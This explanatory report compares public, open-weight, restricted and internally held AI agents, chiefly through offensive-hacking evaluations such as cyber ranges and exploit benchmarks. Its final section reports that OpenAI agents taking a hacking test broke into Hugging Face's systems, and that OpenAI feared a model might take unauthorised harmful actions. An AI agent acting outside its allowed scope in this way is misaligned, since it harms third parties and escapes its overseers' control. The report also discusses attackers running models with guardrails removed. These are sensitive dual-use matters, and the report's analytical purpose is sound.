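# Capability gaps between publicly available and privately built AI agents

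## What is a public AI agent, and what is a privately built one?

An AI agent is an AI model inside a program that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps towards a goal. While a chatbot answers questions, an agent can carry out a task such as repairing a software fault. It reads the files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again until the tests pass or its budget runs out. Public agents, some of them very capable, are available to anyone with a payment card. Private agents are kept inside the companies that developed them, offered only to customers the developer has vetted, or built by a government or firm for its own use. The capability gap is the difference between what public and private agents can do. Its size matters for policy because few people can use or abuse an ability that only private agents have, and because such abilities have tended to become public later.

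### The parts of an agent

An agent has five parts: a model, a scaffold, tools, a running budget and safeguards. The model is the part that companies name and advertise. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the output is useful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

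The software that turns a model into an agent is called a scaffold, or harness. It supplies the standing instructions, stores notes on what has happened so far, breaks the task into pieces and passes the model's commands to tools. The tools documented for OpenAI's security service *Daybreak Red* include web search, file search, a code interpreter, a hosted shell (a command line on a remote computer) and computer use.

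The running budget is the computing time, and therefore the money, that the owner lets the agent spend on a job. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they have more computing power for that reasoning. An owner can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the ones that work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced the results of a search for security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million. That is roughly $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws for which the agents produced a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to gain access. A hobbyist with the same model and scaffold would have run out of money long before producing that many exploits.

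Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers train some into the model so that it refuses certain requests, and add others around it, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, and account bans.

Two agents can differ in any one of these parts. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's Linux work, GPT-6 Cyber, a model with special training for security research, exploited 948 flaws, compared with 166 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. If the two runs had similar budgets, the model accounts for most of that difference. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents with the best outside scaffolds reliably beat minimally scaffolded models at software engineering. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute also gave models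 web search and biology software and tested whether they could fetch DNA sequences from online databases, which a model without such tools cannot do.

Safeguards can be the only difference between a publicly available model and a restricted one. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) says they are the same underlying model at the same price, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

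This makes test results easy to misread. ETV Bharat reported that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test named RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, refused all of them, even in a version for approved defenders. Because Astra refused, its score of zero doesn't show what it could have done. On another test, which involves finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% and Astra scored 32%. All these figures come from OpenAI.

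### The range of access

Open-weight models are the most widely accessible, since anyone with the necessary hardware can download their parameters, run them and modify them. One current example is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, which the Russian technology site iXBT covered in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Its trillion parameters fill a terabyte of memory at one byte each, so running it requires a large server, bought or rented. Mistral warned users that the filters on its own service do not automatically come with the download, and that whoever hosts the model has to supply their own. Mistral also cannot take back the copies that people have already made.

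GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is also public, but it is a closed-weight model, meaning that OpenAI keeps the parameters and everyone else uses the model through its service. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it returns. Because every request passes through OpenAI's service, the company can screen requests and cut off customers.

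Under restricted access, a developer releases a model to vetted users only. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, has been available on these terms since 5 November 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that only selected, approved customers could use it at first. Vetted users do not always get a stronger model, though. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models that refuse fewer requests because OpenAI has adjusted their safeguards for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security research, which also refuse less and are more capable.

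Models for internal use only are the hardest to give a current example of, because outsiders mostly learn of such a model when its developer is about to release it or has decided to delay it. Bengio and colleagues count these models among the main gaps in public evidence. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) mentioned that OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra after safety tests found critical hacking abilities. Some systems never go on sale. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gave the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google had trained on its proprietary data and kept for its own engineers.

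A private agent system is an agent that a state, company or other group has assembled for its own use, on any kind of model. For example, *From Firefox to Linux* (PCQuest, 2026) attributes the results of the Linux search to an automated OpenAI research pipeline that reproduced 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them. Approved customers can rent GPT-6 Cyber, but this doesn't give them ownership of the pipeline. States' private systems are harder to document. Bengio and colleagues report, based on AI companies' own security analyses, that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations, but this doesn't show how much those groups have built themselves.

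A model's place in this range can change within weeks, so any claim about what the public can use needs a date. On 3 September, about a month after the delay, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with general release to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its strongest cyber capabilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers, so the same model was public for some purposes and restricted for others.

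"Public" and "private" therefore describe who has access to an agent, not how good it is. A firm can build a private agent by downloading Mistral Large 4 or renting GPT-6.2 Astra, writing its own scaffold, connecting its own databases and showing the result to nobody. Bengio and colleagues mention an everyday example, a customer service chatbot that one company designs on top of another company's AI system. That chatbot may be entirely private and still be worse than the underlying model at nearly everything. Criminals' agents are private in the same sense. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complained to TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Such an attacker has a private agent built on a public model, which is quite possibly weaker than the defender's but doesn't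 refuse requests.

### Three different comparisons

People who speak of a gap between public and private AI may have any of three comparisons in mind.

Open-weight models can be downloaded, while closed-weight models can only be rented. Comparisons between the two have the most data because both models are usually public and anyone can test them. Published estimates of the gap range from about four to eight months.

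One way to define the gap is to compare the models a developer sells with those it has built but not released. The same company often makes both models being compared, and outsiders cannot test the unreleased one unless the developer lets them.

An off-the-shelf agent is used as the vendor ships it, while an expertly assembled agent is built by specialists with a better scaffold, more tools and a larger budget. Both can use the same model.

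These differences are easy to confuse, as the Linux figures show. The totals of 948 and 166 exploits compare a restricted model with an older general-purpose one, so they mix the effect of restricting access with that of some months of ordinary progress. Both models were closed-weight and ran on OpenAI's own testing system, so the figures don't show how downloadable models perform or how much expert assembly adds. A fair test of the effect of restricting access would compare GPT-6 Cyber with the best model on general sale that week, using the same scaffold and budget, and would count refusals separately from failures.

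Estimates for open-weight models have the opposite problem. They normally measure the lag from a closed model's release, but Delaney and Acharya point out that the models behind the major AI products spend months in internal use before that. If an open-weight model matches a closed one four months after the closed one's release, and the company had already used the closed one internally for three months, people who download the open model are seven months behind the company's staff. The open model's developer also had its model before release, so the gap between the two developers is shorter. Expert assembly can widen the gap when the closed model's developer does it, or narrow it when a skilled team does it with a downloaded model.

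### Score gaps and lags

A gap is commonly stated either as the difference in score on a given date or as a lag, the time one group of models needs to reach a level that another group has already reached. The two measures can change quite differently.

On a hypothetical test scored from 0 to 100, the best private agent starts at 10 and improves every six months. The best public agent reaches each score exactly six months after the private agent does.

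| Month | Private agent | Public agent | Score gap | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 14 | 10 | 4 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 22 | 14 | 8 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 38 | 22 | 16 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 70 | 38 | 32 points | 6 months |

Between month 6 and month 24, the score gap grows eightfold while the lag stays the same. If L(t) is the leader's score at time t and the follower repeats the leader's path with a delay of τ, the gap is L(t) − L(t − τ), which is roughly the delay multiplied by the leader's current pace. The gap therefore widens when the leader speeds up, even if the delay is constant, and narrows when the leader slows near the top of the scale. If the private agent goes on to score 90 and then 98, the gap falls to 20 points and then to 8, and someone who looked only at scores would conclude that the public agent was catching up.

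Some tests measure how long a task an agent can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for it. These task lengths have doubled repeatedly, and when the doubling is steady, a constant lag between two groups of models produces a constant ratio between their task lengths. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models lagged closed models by 4.4 months during a period when the task length of closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). The size of the gap depends on the measure, and the same edition also put it at five points on one general index of capability and three points on another.

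The score gap is more useful for judging what a defender with the weaker agent cannot do today, provided the test resembles the defender's work. The lag matters more for planning, because it helps predict how long only a few people will have an ability. Delaney and Acharya call that interval a possible "adaptation buffer", in which defenders could find and patch flaws before attackers get equally good tools. But a lag can be measured only after the weaker agent catches up, so for the newest private agent it can only be estimated from how long earlier ones kept their lead.

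### Why most of the measurements concern hacking

Most of the evidence on these gaps comes from tests of offensive cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. This is largely because the results are easy to grade, since a computer can check whether an exploit worked. The tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to recover a hidden piece of information, and cyber ranges, in which it has to carry an attack through a simulated network. Testers can reset and rerun both, and the UK AI Security Institute normally ran each of its tasks ten times per model.

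Testing is slower in biology. To find out whether models could write usable laboratory instructions, the Institute had a language model score the instructions on a ten-point scale. It then had to have selected instructions tested in a real laboratory to check whether the scores were valid.

Developers' release decisions are another reason the available evidence focuses on cybersecurity. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, meaning the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That rating gave OpenAI a reason both to restrict the model and to publish comparisons with its other models. Mythos 5.2 also has fewer biology safeguards, but the headline test result TecAdmin relays for it is again about finding software vulnerabilities.

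Findings from hacking probably carry over best to programming and mathematics, where an agent can also check its own work and so turn a large budget into results by discarding whatever fails. In biology, a mistake may not show until someone has done the experiment, so there is less reason to expect extra money and a better scaffold to help as much. The Institute notes that the length of task models can complete has grown at similar rates in several other fields, but this does not imply that the gap between public and private agents is also similar. Even the cybersecurity results are narrower than they may seem. The 948 Linux exploits, as PCQuest explained, were for flaws that let someone who already has limited access to a machine gain more of it, and such flaws do not necessarily allow an attack over the internet.

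## How far do downloadable models trail the best closed ones?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ, even though outsiders can test both kinds of model, because testers choose different tasks and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up. Models a few months apart can also differ greatly in ability. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, gained full control of its target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

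### Calculating a lag

To calculate a lag, a tester takes the open-weight model's score on a test and finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the same test. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. As an example, the table gives the index scores of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and of some earlier closed models.

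| Release date | Model | Weights | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Closed | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 153.7 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Closed | 155.9 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Open | 151.6 |

The lag is five months, because Gemini 3 Pro, the earliest model in the table with at least 151.6 points, came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6. GPT-5 scored too low to count as a match.

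This result is fragile. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have matched GPT-5, and its lag would have been more than eight months. If it had scored two points higher, it would have matched GPT-5.2, and its lag would have been a little over four months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 is wider than that, running from 148.4 to 159.3. The lag varies so much because closed models improve in jumps, so a small change in the open model's score can change which closed model it matches.

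Epoch's average lag for January to May 2026 is four months, shorter than the five in this example. The choice of rule can easily make a difference of that size. A tester who treats two models as level when their scores differ by less than the margin of error will find shorter lags than one who requires equal scores. Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models that OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data can therefore be described as a four-month lag or, in terms that sound much worse, as a gap like the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

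### Putting many tests on one scale

A single test is a poor basis for estimating how far downloadable models trail closed ones, and few models have been evaluated on the same tests. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, addresses both problems. Examiners use it to compare students who answered different questions, by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together.

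The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses the simplest version. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains, every model i has an ability θᵢ and every task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model succeeds at the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. CAISI records models' scores on tasks in a grid, then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce those scores. Some scores can be missing. CAISI ran the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the problems in one hacking test, and used the fitted abilities and difficulties to estimate its score on the whole test. For its overall scale, CAISI fitted 15 benchmarks (standard tests) and 35 models together.

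CAISI then scales the scores so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success, as in chess ratings. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If an open-weight model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A closed model rated 400 points higher has odds of 2.5, so it succeeds 2.5/3.5, or about 71%, of the time. A difference of d points multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400), so 200 points roughly triple them.

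What 400 points are worth in percentage terms depends heavily on the difficulty of the task:

| Success rate of the weaker model | Success rate of a model 400 points higher |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

An open-weight model and the best closed model look almost equal on very easy tasks, and both mostly fail on very hard ones. Someone could therefore make open-weight models seem to have nearly caught up by picking either kind of task and reporting the difference in percentage points.

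CAISI applied the method to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. On a separate scale for hacking, it was close to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February 2026.

The method reduces each model to one number, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and bad at hacking can get the same overall score as one that is mediocre at both. The number is also only as reliable as the tests behind it. CAISI's hacking score for Kimi K3 has an unusually wide margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark.

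### AISI's hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI considered most likely to be the best open-weight models when they were released.

AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks testing skills such as cryptography, breaking into a website or reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). It sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for those with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

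At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

"Comparable" is imprecise. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark reads AISI's chart as placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The usual rule still matches it with Opus 4.5, the earliest model at or above V4-Pro's level. But GPT-5 was over eight months older than V4-Pro, so a stricter reader could fairly call the lag longer than five months.

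These lags are also measured on the day the open-weight model came out, when they are shortest. GLM-5.2 came out 4.3 months after Opus 4.6. Six weeks later, when Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3, anyone still using GLM-5.2 had a model at the level closed models had reached 5.7 months earlier.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which narrow tasks don't show. The range with the most published results, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

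The attacker begins with access to the network. TechInformed, a technology news site, lists the stages that follow: reconnaissance and web exploitation, theft of passwords and other credentials, movement from machine to machine, reverse engineering, an attack on a command-and-control system, tampering with the company's software build pipeline, and finally data theft. The steps are mostly sequential, so a model stuck on one rarely gets to try the rest. Because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half of the work.

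A model's score is the average number of steps it completes over ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. The table combines results that AISI published in spring and summer 2026, some jointly with CAISI.

| Model | Weights | Average steps | Complete attacks in 10 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 |
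| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted access | 22 | 3 |
| Strongest US models, July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

On this range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's overall estimate is four to seven months, with the lower end based on the narrow tasks and the upper end on this result. AISI treats the range as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell from the results why a model gets stuck. The model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may lose track of a long plan.

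DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range, finishing below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks but by more than seven on the range, which suggests that its weakness is in long attacks.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Kimi K3's performance as significantly below that of the most recent frontier models, with 17 steps completed against 28.5. But 17 steps is also slightly better than the result for Opus 4.6, which was only five months older. Both comparisons hold because closed models improved so quickly in those five months. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model that AISI saw finish the range, and by July four closed models on public release had also done so.

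Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The first complete attack by a model intended for open release came about three months after the first by any model. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But one success in ten runs is thin evidence for that rate, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. A real company might also notice the failed attempts, while "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a path that leads to the end.

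The cyber range is now too easy to distinguish the strongest closed models from one another. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI has since built a hardened range, Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved.

### What an attempt costs

Open-weight models are cheaper to run, sometimes by a very large factor. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost AISI about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. At the prices the developers advertise, it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

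| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

AISI ran the open-weight models with other hosting companies, so what people actually pay may differ.

One run of Opus 4.6 on the range costs about as much as 71 runs of V4-Pro. Extra runs help when failure is partly due to chance, as it seems to be for Kimi K3, but they do little for a model that gets stuck at the same step every time.

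### Writing exploits

ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests one skill, which is exploiting known software flaws. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript on web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test awards up to 16 flags for progress. A model earns the lower flags by reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, higher ones by reading and writing memory it shouldn't have access to, and the highest by running code of its choice, which lets an attacker take over the target. The score is the share of all flags the model earns.

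CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI later gave Kimi K3 32%. (They put GLM-5.2 at 24% in the same comparison, so differences of two or three points mean little.)

Kimi K3 scores more than half as high as Mythos Preview by these percentages, but it never managed to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks, which is the outcome that matters most to an attacker. The strongest closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. A model that collects many of the lower flags can crash a browser in many ways without being able to take one over. It could still be useful to a human expert who knows how to do the rest, but ExploitBench does not test that.

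### Estimates from other groups

Epoch AI's figures for general ability have moved in the opposite direction from AISI's figures for hacking. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points. By May 2026, the lag was four months and the gap 8 points. A one-month change is small given how much these numbers depend on individual releases, so the overall gap may have stayed about the same.

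On hacking alone, Epoch AI finds a longer lag than AISI did. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

| Estimate | Date | Lag |
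| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 only | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, overall ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |

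CAISI found that open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, while Epoch found that they are further away. The two groups use different tests. Epoch's hacking estimate also came three months after CAISI's, and the timing could explain part of the difference. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. An open-weight model just below the level of that jump would have had a short lag in June, but a model still below it in the autumn would have a longer lag, even if it had improved in the meantime.

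Few people can run the largest of these models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Mistral Large 4. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

Models that trail by six or seven months can still be dangerous. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

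The most favourable results for open-weight models come from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Wired reported the results in November 2026, and the Romanian news agency Mediafax gives the details. Vals built two simulated environments, one where the models had to enter a company's network through its public website and another where they had to break into one company to reach the network of another. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for approved defenders achieved about 81% of the objectives, and a model from DeepSeek achieved 73%. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol.

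In the harder, two-company environment, GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek achieved 21 (68%). That gap is much wider than the one between the headline figures of 81% and 73%, which are averages over the two tests, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. If they are plain averages, GPT-6 Sol scored about 75% on the single-company network and DeepSeek about 78%. The open-weight model would then have been slightly ahead on the simpler attack and well behind on the longer one, the same pattern that AISI found with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The result covers only two environments and does not measure the distance to GPT-6 Cyber. Alex Zenla, a founder of the security company Edera, warned that American laboratories may have stronger systems they haven't released.

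### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks probably matters most. On three high-school mathematics tests that CAISI ran, GLM-5.2 and the best closed models all scored above 94%, and on one of them GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview. Tests that every model passes can't show a lag. Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard*, a separate test from the network attacks, may have a similar weakness. GPT-6 Sol scored 78%, Kimi K3 75% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 74%. But Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, slightly outscored the much larger Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that the test doesn't distinguish strong models from very strong ones. Kimi K3 also cost more than GPT-6 Sol, at $2.13 per test against $1.34.

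Gaps tend to be larger on long tasks than on short ones. A model that completes each step of an attack with 95% probability completes 32 steps in a row about 19% of the time, while one at 90% per step does so about 3% of the time. Real attacks don't follow this calculation exactly, because the model can retry a step or look for a way around it, but small differences in reliability still add up.

A low token limit can hide these differences. GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7 of "The Last Ones", and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it got stuck while Opus 4.6 continued to step 16. If AISI had stopped both models early, GLM-5.2 would have appeared to match Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. With the full 100 million tokens, it matched Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. The token limit mattered less on AISI's narrow tasks. When AISI raised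 it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

Most testers also put little effort into getting the best out of open-weight models. AISI did no special tuning and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) also objects to testing models one at a time. In ten simulated break-ins, DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than the open-weight GLM 5.1 but approached the problems differently, so an attacker, who is free to use both, could do more than either model's score suggests.

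Better software around a model may add even more. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their hacking ability, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that with an attack harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, which had scored 67 points more. Sonnet 5 is a closed model, and Booz Allen had not tested open-weight models with optimised harnesses, so the same software might not lift GLM-5.3 by as much. Still, the result is a good reason to treat lags measured with simple scaffolds as upper estimates of how far a skilled team with an open-weight model is behind an ordinary user of a closed one.

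Leaked test questions push the estimates the other way, making the gap look smaller. Questions and answers published online can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also tune a model to do well on a well-known test. Across 17 benchmarks of mostly general ability, open-weight models in the first half of 2026 trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Leakage is the obvious explanation, but poor hosting could also lower open models' scores on private tests. Testers often send private questions to outside hosting companies instead of the model's developer, and some of those hosts run the models badly. Closed developers sometimes see private questions too. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which could make the gap on that test look too large.

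Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that no developer could train on it. Models had to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2's versions passed 42% of the hidden checks, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, Opus 4.8 87% and GPT-5.5 81%. The tests differ in more than secrecy, so leakage can't account for all of the discrepancy, but a buyer who relied on the public test would have badly misjudged how far GLM-5.2 trailed. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 scored better in its developer's evaluations than in CAISI's. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to benchmarks as well, though as a founder of Anthropic he has a commercial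 interest in the comparison.

The lag of four to seven months exaggerates what a criminal gives up by using an open-weight model instead of a closed one. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off, which is the right way to find out what a model can do. But an ordinary customer gets the version with safeguards on, which may block the same request, whereas GLM-5.2 never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks.

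### From months to task length

A lag in months is easier to picture as a ratio of task lengths. If the lag is L months and task length doubles every D months, the ratio is 2^(L/D). This formula gave the ratio of 1.74 for Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months.

Before the jump of April 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lag means the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4/4.7)), and a seven-month lag means tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(7/4.7)). When the best closed model can complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, the best open-weight model can complete tasks of about five and a half hours with a four-month lag, or three and a half hours with a seven-month lag. A ten-month lag, the upper end of AISI's range for 2025, would have meant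 a factor of 4.4.

The conversion assumes that task length doubles at a steady pace, that open-weight models follow the same path as closed ones, and that a lag measured by scores on short tasks also holds for task length. The assumption about lag is doubtful, because GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro both did worse on the long attack than on the narrow tasks. The assumption of steady doubling has already failed, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend. If the doubling time fell to three months, lags of four and seven months would mean factors of 2.5 and 5. AISI said in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. Kimi K3 completed only one attack and did not achieve full code execution on ExploitBench, which suggests that open-weight models had repeated only part of the jump by then.

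## How far ahead are the models that developers hold back?

Testers measure open-weight models' lag from the day a closed model goes on sale, but by then the developer's staff may be using a better one. In the best-documented cases of 2026, a developer had a model at least one to ten weeks before the public could use that model or its successor. These figures are minimums, because outsiders rarely learn when a model first became usable inside the company, and some models have never gone on sale. Even a few weeks can matter. OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra about four weeks before its release, while customers had GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the two, only Astra later solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range.

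### Why developers hold models back

Some of the delay is ordinary testing. Delaney and Acharya describe months of internal use in which companies check a new model for dangerous abilities and refine it. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government asked developers to voluntarily give it access to some models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to the trade magazine R&D World. Outside testing can be much shorter. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released it four days later.

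Security worries delayed GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, as GPT-6 Cyber does, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirms that Astra is rated Critical. In one expert-led test, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened an HTML file. In another, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

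OpenAI worried that customers might misuse Astra and that the model might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. Keeping a model off the market does little to prevent such unauthorised actions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It kept a large training run for later versions of Astra on hold until 28 August.

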